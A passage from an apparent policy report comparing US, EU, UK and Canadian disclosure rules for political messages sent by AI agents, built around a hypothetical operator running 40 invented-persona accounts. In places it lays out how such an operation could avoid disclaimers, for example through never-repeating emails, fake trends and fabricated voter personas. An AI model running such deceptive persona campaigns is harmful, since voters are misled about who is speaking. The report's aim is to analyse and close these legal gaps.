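| Letters and faxes | More than 500 identical or substantially similar items in 30 days | Committees always; others for express advocacy or a request for contributions |
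| Phone calls | More than 500 identical or substantially similar calls in 30 days | Same as for letters |
| Emails | More than 500 substantially similar emails, with no time limit | Political committees only |
| Unpaid social media posts | None | Generally nobody |

### An audience of 50,000

The 50,000-person threshold applies to electioneering communications. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electioneering communication* limits these to ads that run within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. There is no minimum audience for ads in presidential general elections.

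The audience count includes everyone who could receive the ad, whether or not they watched it. For a cable system, it is the number of subscribers in the district multiplied by the average household size. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone service, publishes audience figures on its website. A sponsor can check them before buying the ad, and has a complete defence if they show an audience below 50,000.

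The regulation expressly exempts internet communications, email and phone calls. A cable ad can therefore need a disclaimer even if nobody watches it, while an unpaid post read by ten million people does not. If one of the posts in the standing example became that popular, the operator's obligations under the disclaimer and reporting rules would not change.

One practical reason to treat broadcasts and online posts differently is that a broadcaster's potential audience is known in advance, while nobody can predict how many people will see a post. A disclaimer duty that began at 50,000 views would take effect only after the post had been viewed 50,000 times without a disclaimer. It would apply to a teenager whose joke spread unexpectedly, but could easily miss the agent's operator. If each of the agent's 2,000 daily posts got 100 views, they would total 200,000 views a day without any post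 coming near the threshold.

### What makes messages "substantially similar"?

The other thresholds depend on how alike the messages are. In 1995 the FEC treated messages as substantially similar if they would have been the same except for details such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. When it proposed using that test for mass mailings in 2002, commenters pointed out that a group could easily get around it by changing one sentence every 490 letters, so that it never sent more than 500 of the same version. Other letters were largely identical but had a separate paragraph for groups such as retired teachers or people with a particular hobby.

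The FEC (2002) responded by widening the definition. Messages now count as substantially similar if they include "substantially the same template or language" and differ only in "non-material respects". The FEC used the same wording for phone calls after commenters noted that conversations vary even when callers follow a script.

The definition of "substantially similar" formally covers only letters and calls. The email rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, uses the phrase without defining it, so a committee could argue for the narrower meaning from 1995. The wider meaning is more likely to apply. In the FEC's *Disclaimers, Fraudulent Solicitation, Civil Penalties, and Personal Use of Campaign Funds* (2002), the agency said it wanted "simplicity and symmetry" across its rules, and it chose the 500-email threshold partly to match the one for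 mail.

The email rule is stricter than the mail rule in that it has no 30-day window. A committee that sent 20 similar emails a week would pass 500 in the 26th week. The rule also covers emails to people who asked for them. It originally applied only to "unsolicited" email, but the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) dropped the word because commenters found it confusing. Some commenters wanted to replace the message count with a spending threshold, suggesting figures from $250 to $25,000, but an agent as cheap as the one in the running example could easily stay below $250.

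### 10,000 emails, no two alike

Fortune (2023) published a scenario in which an AI system called Clogger writes countless unique messages for each voter during a campaign. A smaller version is enough to test the email rule. Suppose a PAC that supports Marsh gives an agent a list of 10,000 voters and tells it to email each one the argument most likely to persuade them, ending with a request for their vote. A nurse gets an email about the county hospital, and a farmer gets one about water rights. Every email has its own argument and wording.

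The best argument for requiring a disclaimer is that the agent's instructions are the template. The regulation refers to a template *or* language, so messages can be substantially similar without sharing many words. The FEC widened the definition to stop senders from escaping it through small changes, and an agent makes many more changes at almost no cost. All 10,000 emails also have the same sender, purpose and final request. Voters have as much reason to want the PAC's name on them as on 10,000 copies of one letter.

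The argument against treating the emails as substantially similar is that they must *include* the same template, and an email doesn't include the instructions that produced it. The messages may also differ only in minor details, such as a name or a town, but the argument is the substance of a political message. If a shared purpose were enough, nearly everything a PAC sent in support of Marsh would be substantially similar, and the phrase would have no effect.

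The second argument is stronger on the current text, but it depends on the emails really being different, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. If the 10,000 emails fall into fewer than 20 groups of similar messages, at least one group must contain more than 500. Agents may also start using the same phrases, as they did in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. A shared layout, with the same header, donation button and closing lines, would also look like a template in the ordinary sense.

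Few committees would have a good reason to take the risk, because software can add a disclaimer to every email automatically. The exception would be a PAC that wanted to hide its name from voters, and voters would most want to know about that kind of PAC.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that never repeats itself would stay below 200 similar messages as easily as below 500. California's definition of a mass mailing begins above 200 substantially similar pieces, according to the City of South San Francisco's *Mass Mailing Rules for Candidates*. The state's email threshold is also 200, counted over a calendar month, in the rules published by the Town of Yucca Valley.

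### Conversations by text

Campaigns already use AI to hold separate conversations with large numbers of voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters, although Parsi is "personally pretty against AI". Such chatbots work from material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

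Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts. Another company, Convos, was working with roughly 50 campaigns, up from 10 the year before. These are the companies' own figures, and their clients often prefer not to be named.

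It is unclear whether the 500-call threshold covers texts. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a telephone bank as more than 500 "telephone calls" and excludes internet communications sent over telephone lines. Another definition in the same set of rules treats SMS messages as a way of contacting voters "by telephone", which suggests that texts could count. But it could equally suggest that the FEC mentions texts explicitly when it wants to include them. In a 2002 advisory opinion, the FEC excused text messages from disclaimers under its exception for small items because a text could then hold only 160 characters, a reason that is much weaker on a modern phone.

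If texts do count, the rule would usually cover a campaign's first message. A Republican strategist told Javaid that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and that the AI takes over when the voter replies. Hundreds of voters therefore receive much the same opening. The AI's replies vary between conversations, so there may never be 500 similar ones, but a voter could scroll up and find the campaign's name in the opening text. If the agent writes a different opening for each voter, the rule no longer requires the name there.

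Private conversations are also harder for outsiders to check than public posts. Deseret News (2026) reported that chatbots were delivering candidates' talking points in private texts in this year's races. Journalists and opponents see only the texts that recipients choose to share. One voter in Ohio told Javaid that even if an AI gave her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

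The rule for unpaid posts also applies to private messages on a social network, so an individual's agent generally doesn't have to include a disclaimer, however many people it contacts.

### Phone calls, whoever pays

An individual operator has more duties if the agent makes phone calls. If the agent in the running example called 600 voters in a month with one script urging a vote for the candidate, the calls would be a telephone bank and would need a disclaimer, although the same person's 60,000 posts would not.

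The similarity test is hard to apply to Ashley, the AI caller in Shamaine Daniels's campaign. Ashley called thousands of voters over one weekend and used their profiles to tailor each conversation to the issues they cared about, according to *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller*. The FEC widened its definition to allow for callers who stray from a script, but it didn't consider callers who have no script. An operator might also argue that calls made through internet software fall under the exclusion for internet communications, but that argument is weak when the voter answers an ordinary phone.

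Telephone law avoids these difficulties because its main rules for artificial voices don't depend on how similar the messages are or on payment for political advertising. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calls to mobile phones, including political ones, in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to receive them. Noncommercial callers may make such calls to a home landline without consent, but only three times in 30 days. The FCC's rules also require the message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call.

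In February 2024, weeks after a fake Joe Biden voice called voters in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that these restrictions cover AI-generated voices. The restrictions cover artificial voices whether or not they imitate a real person. Dawn's *AI bot 'Jennifer' calling California voters for Congress hopeful* therefore describes the ruling too narrowly, as a ban on "cloned" voices that didn't affect Jennifer, another caller built by Ashley's developer, because Jennifer didn't pretend to be anyone else.

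The ruling now carries less weight in court because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial", but that would be a strange reading of an ordinary word. The law would restrict such calls even if the FCC had never ruled on them.

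People who receive unlawful calls can sue under this law for $500 per call, so 1,000 calls could cost an operator $500,000. The restriction on artificial voices doesn't apply to written texts. The law's separate limits on automatic dialling mostly don't apply to campaign texts either. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that those limits cover only equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence, and campaigns normally text people from a voter list.

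### Paying for the appearance of a trend

A campaign can also use many messages to get a larger audience for free. Adam Silver, chair of California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, warned about this practice in Campaigns & Elections' *California’s Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* (2026) and called it "trend simulation". It builds on clipping, which means paying people to post short extracts from a longer speech or interview.

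In trend simulation, a client pays agencies to post thousands of clips at once without revealing that anyone paid for them. The platform's software treats the burst of posts as genuine interest and recommends the clips to users who seem likely to care about them. Silver sees nothing wrong with clipping itself but objects to tricking people into thinking that a candidate has more support than they do. Silver said the practice is nearly universal in entertainment but did not know of any political case that the commission had come across.

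Federal rules would probably not require a disclaimer on the clips, even if millions of people saw them. Under the FEC's approach to influencers, only a payment to the platform counts as promotion, and here the client pays the agencies while the platform spreads the clips without charge. A PAC would still have to report what it paid the agencies.

An agent could remove most of that spending as well. At the 14 cents Bohrnsen's agencies spent on each picture ad, 5,000 items would cost $700, and cutting clips from an existing speech might cost less. Fooling the platform would be harder, since 40 new accounts with no followers are less convincing than thousands of people who already have an audience. If it worked, the operator would get the kind of reach that advertisers pay for, without anyone paying the platform to promote anything.

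## Do laws on bots, AI-made content and paid influencers reach AI agents?

Some of these laws reach AI agents, but few would tell a voter who is behind one. They can apply even when no one has paid a platform, so they can cover posts that the federal disclaimer rules miss. Bot laws require operators to disclose that an account is automated, and AI-content laws often require publishers to disclose that a picture or recording is artificial. Only influencer laws require the post to name the payer, and they apply only when a campaign or other committee pays someone else to publish it.

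| Law | What triggers it | Who must comply | What the voter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | Using an automated account to deceive someone in order to influence a vote | The person using the bot | The account is a bot |
| State AI-content laws | Deceptive AI-made images, audio or video, usually of a candidate and close to an election | Anyone under most laws, only committees under some | AI made or altered the content |
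| Federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation | Falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party | Candidates and their agents; anyone who asks for money | Nothing, because it is a ban and not a labelling rule |
| California's influencer law | A committee pays someone to post about a candidate or ballot measure | The paid poster and the committee | Which committee paid |

### California's bot law

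California passed the first American bot law, SB 1001, in 2018. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, traces the law to US intelligence reports that foreign agents had used social media to influence the 2016 election. Experts also worried that automated accounts could make an unpopular view look popular. The law took effect in July 2019 and places its duty on whoever uses a bot rather than whoever built it.

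The accounts in the standing example fit the definition of a bot in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*. An account counts if "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts "are not the result of a person". The law would cover almost nothing if an operator could avoid it by arguing that everything the agent posts results from the operator's instruction, because every bot has a user who set it going. An operator who personally wrote half of each account's posts would have a better defence.

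SB 1001's ban applies to bots on platforms of any size. Section 17940 defines an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million US visitors a month, but the ban doesn't use that term. The law firm Perkins Coie treats the figure as part of an exemption for service providers. Someone who runs a bot on a small local forum therefore still has to comply, and a company such as X has no duty under SB 1001 to look for other people's bots.

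Intent is harder to establish. The ban in California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* requires an intent to mislead someone about the bot's "artificial identity". An operator who gave 40 accounts human names and photographs would struggle to deny that intent. If the agent invented the names itself after being told only to help the candidate, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator meant it to pass as human. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) warned that the law's references to intent would make violations harder to prove.

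SB 1001 applies only if the operator also has the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". Suppose an account called Denise posts, "I've been a nurse at the county hospital for 20 years, and Marsh saved it." Denise doesn't exist, so the content is false. If the account posts only "Vote for Marsh", the speaker is still invented, but the message contains no false statement. A prosecutor could argue that voters take the post for a real supporter's opinion, which makes the supporter part of the content. The operator has the better argument, because the statute lists deception about identity and deception about content separately. SB 1001 therefore probably doesn't cover many of the posts in the standing example, which only urge a vote.

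Even when the law applies, the operator can avoid liability by disclosing clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot. Readers would then stop mistaking 40 accounts for 40 supporters, but they still wouldn't know that one person ran all 40, or who that person was.

SB 1001 sets no penalties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. That law deals with business practices, so it is better suited to a company using bots to sell things than to a volunteer using them to support a candidate. An article published by ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, found no sign that legislators meant to let private citizens sue. Legislators had expected enforcement to cost only tens of thousands of dollars, less than one full-time attorney for a year.

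*Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), a study that tested AI-run accounts using a fictional California ballot measure, called the path to enforcement unclear. There appears to be no reported case of California using SB 1001 against a political bot.

A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the need to prove an intent to deceive. It covered bots that communicate autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Their users would have had to ensure the bots identified themselves at first contact and answered truthfully when asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The bill's author agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). An operator who read every post before it went out might therefore have been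 exempt.

The Assembly passed the bill 77–2, but a Senate committee shelved it in August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025). AB 410 would have covered the running example much better than SB 1001 does, because "Vote for Marsh" from an unlabelled bot would have been a violation. But like SB 1001, it would have required disclosure only that the account was automated.

Other states offer little to compare. The Regulatory Review refers to bot disclosure laws in "several states" but gives only California's as an example.

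### Laws on AI-made content

State laws on AI-made election content are much more common. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with political deepfake laws in July 2026. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) counted 26 up to 2025. Most either ban "materially deceptive" AI content or require a label on it, and most apply only during a period of 30 to 120 days before an election. They generally bind members of the public as well as campaigns.

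Both points have exceptions. WashU Law's *Political Media* cites California's AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an ad. Minnesota forbids people to circulate unauthorised deepfakes of candidates with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, even if the deepfakes are labelled.

A plain-text post such as "Vote for Marsh" usually falls outside these laws because it doesn't depict anyone. If the agent made a video in which Marsh's opponent appeared to confess to a crime, the operator would have to label it in many states and could break the law in Minnesota even with the label. The label would show that AI made the video, but not who ran the agent.

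Gueorguieva and colleagues also examined whether the laws affect what campaigns publish. They gathered text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates in a set of 12,977, covering elections from 2023 to 2025, and used software to detect AI-made material. The amount rose over the period, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Candidates in states with these laws used modestly less AI-made material in federal races, but the researchers found no such difference in state and local races. These results suggest that the laws have little effect on the ordinary campaign text that an agent would write. They are weak evidence that the laws have failed, since nearly all of the laws leave non-deceptive content alone.

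Requiring a label on everything AI writes might not help readers much. Silver, the head of California's campaign finance regulator, told Campaigns & Elections that if every ad made with any help from AI carried a notice, people would probably ignore the notices. He also cited research by the political consultants' trade association, which found that an AI notice changes how some voters interpret a message. Campaigns therefore have a reason to avoid the label even when they have nothing to hide.

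In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, struck down two of these laws, both from California. He held that AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about elections, violated the First Amendment. He found that AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The case did not cover California's labelling rule for committees, and Silver was still discussing how to apply that rule a year later. A federal appeals court left Minnesota's ban in force in 2025 without deciding whether it was constitutional. Prosecutors could therefore use such laws today in fewer than the 31 states counted.

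### The FEC's refusal to write AI rules

After the FEC deadlocked over Public Citizen's first petition in June 2023, the group filed another in July. It asked the FEC to state that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. This time the commissioners voted unanimously to invite comments, and they received more than 2,000. On 19 September 2024 they closed the petition without opening a rulemaking.

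They issued an interpretive rule instead, the Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, which confirmed that the ban covers AI but created no new duties. The ban itself consists of two prohibitions:

- **Damaging impersonation.** Federal candidates, their employees and agents may not falsely present themselves as acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages it.
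- **Fraudulent fundraising.** Nobody may falsely claim to act for a candidate or party in order to ask for contributions.

Only the prohibition on damaging impersonation is limited to candidates and their agents, not FECA as a whole.

*Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* gives an example of each offence. In the 2000 election, the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican House candidate in California, sent a letter under the Orange County Democrats' letterhead criticising the Democratic candidate. The campaign put its own disclaimer in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. In a case that a court decided in 2010, the founder of the Republican Victory Committee had raised nearly $50,000 by pretending that the group represented the Republican Party.

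The operator in the standing example does neither. They have no connection to any campaign, and the posts are appeals for votes rather than money. If the agent posted "I'm with the Marsh campaign, please chip in $10", the ban on fraudulent fundraising could apply. But an operator who didn't know about such posts could argue that they had not "fraudulently" misrepresented anything.

Cooksey gave several reasons for going no further. FECA doesn't give the FEC general authority over false campaign ads, and Public Citizen accepted that a new rule couldn't stop deepfakes by outside groups. He also argued that the FEC lacked technical expertise, that limits on AI ads might violate the First Amendment, and that campaigns had used AI too little to provide much evidence for a rule. The last reason is out of date after the spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms. His argument about legal authority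 is as strong as before, because Congress hasn't changed the statute.

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a different approach, in which stations would announce on air when a political ad contains AI-generated content and note it in their political advertising files. The FEC's leaders had already disagreed about the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cooksey told the FCC that the plan would infringe on the FEC's jurisdiction, while Weintraub thought the FCC could contribute expertise in telecommunications.

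The proposal has stalled. Brendan Carr, who voted against it, became FCC chair in January 2025, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reported in June 2026 that federal law still didn't regulate deepfake political ads. The rule would have applied to broadcasters and similar licensees, so it wouldn't have covered an agent's social media posts.

### Can an agent's account be a paid poster?

Austin (2026), in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*, reports that California and Texas are the only states that require people to disclose when a campaign has paid them to post. Before California's 2026 primary for governor, Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 Instagram followers, began a video supporting Tom Steyer with the words "This is an ad." In 2023, the FEC declined to require such disclosure for federal races. New York's legislature is considering a similar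 rule, and bills in Utah and Georgia have failed.

California's *Government Code section 84513*, passed in 2023, requires that if a committee pays a person to post for or against a candidate or ballot measure, the post must say that the committee paid. The suggested wording is "The author was paid by", followed by the committee's name and identification number. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Advertisements by a Paid Third-Party Influencer* (2024) applies this rule to posts that look like the speaker's own opinion and appear on an account that doesn't belong to the candidate or committee.

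So far the law has been hard to enforce. Silver explained that his commission could not fine a poster who left out the notice, or the committee that had paid for the post. It could act against a committee only for failing to tell the poster that the notice was required. The commission could also ask a court to order the poster to comply, but Austin notes that this can take months, and the election may be over by then. The commission is investigating several allegations that creators failed to disclose payments from Steyer's campaign.

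AB 1130, which became law on 19 September 2026, closes that gap. According to CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026), the poster and the committee will be jointly liable for penalties, so the commission can recover the full amount from either. Fines can reach $5,000 per violation. Committees must warn posters about the penalties and identify these payments in their campaign reports. Under California's usual timetable for new laws, the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, too late for the midterms. Dustin Torreverde, a content creator in Southern California, told Austin that small creators would find it very hard to pay for lawyers if the state penalised them.

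An agent can't be the "person" whom a committee pays, but whoever runs it can. In the earlier example, a PAC pays an agency whose contractor runs an agent with 400 accounts. Suppose Marsh is running for governor of California. The committee's money pays someone to publish, on accounts that aren't the committee's own, posts that look like the opinions of ordinary voters, so each post should name the committee. "The author was paid by" is an odd phrase for software, but the statute accepts any substantially similar wording. The contractor could object that the agency, not the committee, made the payment, but if that were right, any committee could avoid the law by hiring an intermediary.

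Section 84513 is a poor fit if the committee's own staff run the agent, because the committee is paying an AI company for software and that company doesn't post anything. The statute also exempts posts on the committee's own accounts, which might include accounts it secretly controls. California's separate rules for committees' online ads could apply to those posts instead. Employees may post on their personal accounts without a notice if staff time is the only cost. That exception probably wouldn't cover an employee who used an agent, because the committee would normally pay for the AI model too.

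The law doesn't apply to the standing example because no committee pays the operator and the candidate is running for the US Senate. Silver said California doesn't really have the ability to regulate federal campaigns.

For state races, California's reporting rules could be more useful to voters than the notice. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reporting an Expenditure for Paid Online Communications* requires a committee that pays for posts to report the payee, the public username of whoever provides the content, and the name or address of each site where it appears. If that applies to each of an agent's accounts, the committee with 400 of them would have to list 400 usernames. A voter who had argued with one of those accounts could look up its username and find out who had paid, which federal reports don't allow.

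### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review lists bot disclosure laws among the task force's possible targets. In March, the White House published a framework that recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

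The task force can sue a state but must persuade a court to block the law. Congress could override state laws directly. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, published when Maryland adopted its law, describes continuing attempts by the administration and some congressional Republicans to do so. Congress had not passed such a measure by summer 2026.

An override would be most likely to affect the deepfake laws, which single out AI, and perhaps SB 1001. It would be less likely to affect California's influencer law, because that law applies to paid posts whether a person or a program writes them.

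## How do other democracies decide who must identify themselves?

Other democracies consider who is speaking as well as whether anyone paid for the post. In Britain and Australia, parties and candidates must put their names even on unpaid posts. Private individuals rarely have to, so the operator in the standing example would not need to include a notice in the European Union or the United Kingdom, and probably not in Canada. The answer is less clear in Australia, where the rules count the cost of producing an ad. Brazil bans electoral posts from accounts set up under a false identity.

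### The EU's definition and its "in-house activities"

Most of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers political advertising in any medium that reaches people in the EU, wherever the sponsor lives.

Article 3 defines political advertising as a message that meets two tests. First, it must be the kind of message people normally provide for pay, be produced through an organisation's "in-house activities", or belong to a series of linked ads under a contract. Second, it must either come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or someone acting for one, or be "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or lawmaking.

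Under the EU rule, the sponsor is the natural or legal person "at whose request or on whose behalf" someone prepares or publishes the ad. An agent is neither kind of person, but its operator easily fits the description. The US test is whether the operator paid in order to influence an election. The EU test is whether the ad itself appears designed to do so, judging by signs such as its wording, timing and audience. If an agent told only to gain followers ends up posting "Vote for Marsh", the post would probably meet the EU test, whatever its operator intended.

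Suppose a German party's staff run an agent that promotes the party's candidate from 40 accounts, without paying any platform. This is political advertising under the EU definition in Article 3 because the party made the messages with its own resources. Someone who read only that article would expect a label on every post.

The labelling rules don't apply, however, because they cover political advertising *services*, and a platform that carries a post without charging for that particular message isn't providing one. The regulation's preamble adds that in-house activities are relevant only to the separate chapter on targeting. A consultation draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) gives the example of a candidate who writes and posts her own messages and doesn't have to disclose anything. A party that posts a PR firm's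 material on its own account doesn't need a label either, although the firm has duties of its own.

The campaign group Liberties (2025) complained that the draft's wording on in-house activities was unclear. The Commission published the final version, *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), two days before the rules took effect. Calabrese's (2026) guide for civil society groups, *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, quotes a passage with the same meaning from the final text and concludes that unpromoted posts fall outside the labelling rules.

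### What the EU rules do catch

The targeting chapter applies when someone uses personal data to address an online political ad only to particular people. Suppose the German party's agent reads voters' profiles and sends each voter a private message about the issue they seem to care about most. The party would need to have collected the data from those voters themselves, with their explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. It could not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions, even with consent. A public post is much less likely to count as targeting.

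Paying the person who posts can trigger the EU's labelling rules, although it doesn't trigger a disclaimer in the United States. The EU exempts ordinary users' uploads unless a third party has paid the user for the political ad. Benefits in kind count as payment, so a user who posted about a pending law in exchange for an expenses-paid trip to Brussels would lose the exemption.

In the earlier example, an agency's contractor ran 400 accounts with a PAC's money. In the EU, the contractor would be a publisher of political advertising. Each post would need a label with the sponsor's name, the election concerned and a link to a notice giving the amount spent. Under the preamble, authorities should look past artificial contracts to whoever really provides the service, which makes it harder to avoid the duty by adding another intermediary.

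An AI company's status is less clear. Copywriters and advertising agencies count as providers because they help prepare the message. Purely ancillary suppliers don't, and the preamble lists "computer services" as a possible example, provided the supplier has no direct influence on content. That description is an awkward fit for software that writes the whole message. But the Commission's draft says ancillary suppliers typically lack control over the advertising or knowledge of their part in it, which fits a company selling general access to a model.

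A firm that sold a ready-made campaigning agent would be closer to a copywriter. It would have to ask customers whether their project was political and keep records for seven years. Investigators could then find evidence of the operation in those records even if none of the posts carried a label.

### Whose opinion is it?

The EU regulation exempts political opinions "expressed in a personal capacity". The operator in the running example could claim this exemption, since nobody pays them and they presumably want the candidate to win.

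The preamble lists several factors that could count against the claim, including whether the message promotes an election campaign, whether the speaker is generally active in campaigning, and whether the message goes to an indefinite number of people. At least two of these apply to the standing example. A more basic difficulty is that readers see the opinions of 40 invented people. Even if the operator agrees with all of them, someone who speaks as both a retired nurse and a young farmer is hardly speaking in a personal capacity.

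The operator would probably lose that argument but still not need a label, because no advertising service is involved. The same gap weakens the EU's protection against foreign interference. In the three months before an election, providers may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU, a rule the European Commission (2025) described as a way to prevent such interference. But a foreign operator can run an agent on free accounts without buying an advertising service, unless the agent's supplier counts as a provider.

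The EU's AI Act adds some duties that depend on the technology used. In *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) explain that the Act treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. An amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI-generated material about public affairs.

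### The platforms stop selling political ads

The EU's labels for political ads work best when a platform sells the ad, but the biggest platforms have stopped selling them in the EU. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Google objected that the EU's definition of a political ad could cover so many issues that it couldn't reliably identify such ads at scale. LinkedIn and TikTok don't accept political ads either, according to Calabrese.

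Bressanelli and Bernardi question whether a company with Google's resources was unable to do the sorting. Either way, the public lost information when Google removed seven years of EU political ads from its archive. When the briefing came out in May 2026, the Commission had not yet opened the public database meant to hold new ads.

Hungary's 2026 election gave an early indication of how campaigners respond to Google's and Meta's bans on political ads. *The Houdini Ads*, a report by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, found that most major political advertisers disappeared from the two platforms. The main pro-government disinformation actors turned to loyal influencers and "organic and pseudo-organic" engagement, and also tried to get ads past the platforms' filters. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban* similarly concludes that the bans made paid political content harder to find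 but didn't eliminate it.

Neither account shows that Hungarian campaigns used AI agents. But a campaign that can't buy ads has more reason to want large numbers of unpaid posts, which agents can produce cheaply and which mostly don't need labels under EU law. The withdrawal may therefore have made the exemption for unpaid posts more important than legislators expected.

### Britain's imprints

The UK's Elections Act 2022 requires some digital campaign material to carry an "imprint" with the name and address of whoever is responsible for it. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) sets out separate tests for paid and unpaid material.

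Anyone who pays to publish a political advert needs an imprint. Material counts as a paid advert only if someone pays the platform specifically to publish it as an advert. Paying to create the material doesn't count, so a subscription to an AI model would not make a post a paid advert. Paying an agency or an influencer to post on their own accounts doesn't count either.

The American rules leave open whether buying a subscription turns an account's posts into paid adverts. Under the British guidance, a subscription that buys a certain type of account, such as Twitter Blue, doesn't turn all of the subscriber's posts into paid adverts, but paying to boost a post makes that post one. In the version of the standing example with 40 subscriptions, a British operator would therefore not need an imprint, even if the subscriptions made the posts more visible.

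Unpaid material needs an imprint if it seeks to influence an election and comes from a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a registered non-party campaigner, or from someone acting on their behalf. This is the largest difference from both the American and the EU rules. If a British party ran the agent, all 2,000 posts a day would need the party's name and address, so the party would have to identify itself behind each of the 40 supposed supporters. The imprint would normally have to be in the post itself. If the platform made that impracticable, it could be in the account's profile, one click away.

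The imprint must identify the "promoter" (whoever caused the material to be published) and anyone else on whose behalf it is published. When an employee posts for an organisation as part of their job, the organisation is the promoter. An agent's operator fits the definition of promoter even if they never read a post, because they started the agent. If a party hires a contractor to run the agent, the contractor may be the promoter, but the imprint must also name the party.

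A party couldn't easily blame the software for an unexpected post. Staff may post their own views on their own accounts without an imprint, but an agent doesn't act in a private capacity. The purpose test is also objective, so material counts if people can reasonably regard it as intended to win votes, even if the campaigner's main aim was something else. The guidance gives the example of a group that wants parties to adopt a policy and promotes those that already have. An agent told to build support for a hospital bill would be doing much the same thing if it promoted candidates who back the bill.

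These tests don't depend on whether a person or a program wrote the post. Ministers can also use secondary legislation to update the definitions of the material covered, so they could respond to new technology without another Act.

### Small groups lose their exemption

The operator in the running example isn't a party, a candidate or a registered campaigner, so the unpaid posts need no imprint. When the UK government introduced the rules, it promised that members of the public would never need an imprint for "their own personal political opinion" unless they paid to advertise it. The law goes further than this promise, because it exempts unpaid posts by private individuals whether or not the opinions are their own.

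Small campaign groups have had the same freedom, because non-party campaigners need to register only if they spend above a threshold, which the 2022 Act set at £10,000 for UK-wide campaigning. That amount would buy about 13 million posts at a tenth of a cent each and $1.30 to the pound. The threshold once separated small groups from influential ones, but it does this poorly when a small group can afford an agent.

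The UK government's *Imprints* (2026), a policy paper on its Representation of the People Bill, calls the exemption for low-spending groups a loophole. The bill would require imprints on unpaid campaign material from any third-party campaigner except an individual. Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) page lists a House of Lords version dated 3 September 2026. Scotland has already made a similar change for its own elections. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026), a 2025 Act covers unpaid digital material from unregistered campaign groups.

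The government left individuals out to avoid burdening people who are "simply expressing their political opinions online". The FEC had the same concern in 2006, and in both cases it applies better to an ordinary user than to an operator with 40 accounts. The new distinction between groups and individuals may also be hard to apply. If two friends share the cost of an agent, they might count as a campaign group that needs an imprint or as two individuals who don't.

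### Canada, Australia and Brazil

The Canada Elections Act requires third parties to identify themselves on election advertising. Its definition of advertising excludes "personal political views" that an individual transmits over the internet on a non-commercial basis. The operator in this report's example is an individual and isn't running a business, but it's unclear whether the AI agent's posts count as the operator's "personal" views.

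The operator could argue that the agent only repeats their own view that people should vote for the candidate. That is convincing if a post just says "Vote for Marsh". It is less convincing when the agent chooses an argument the operator has never considered, and weak when the agent invents a nurse's life story. If the operator never sees the posts, it is difficult to call all 60,000 a month an expression of their personal views.

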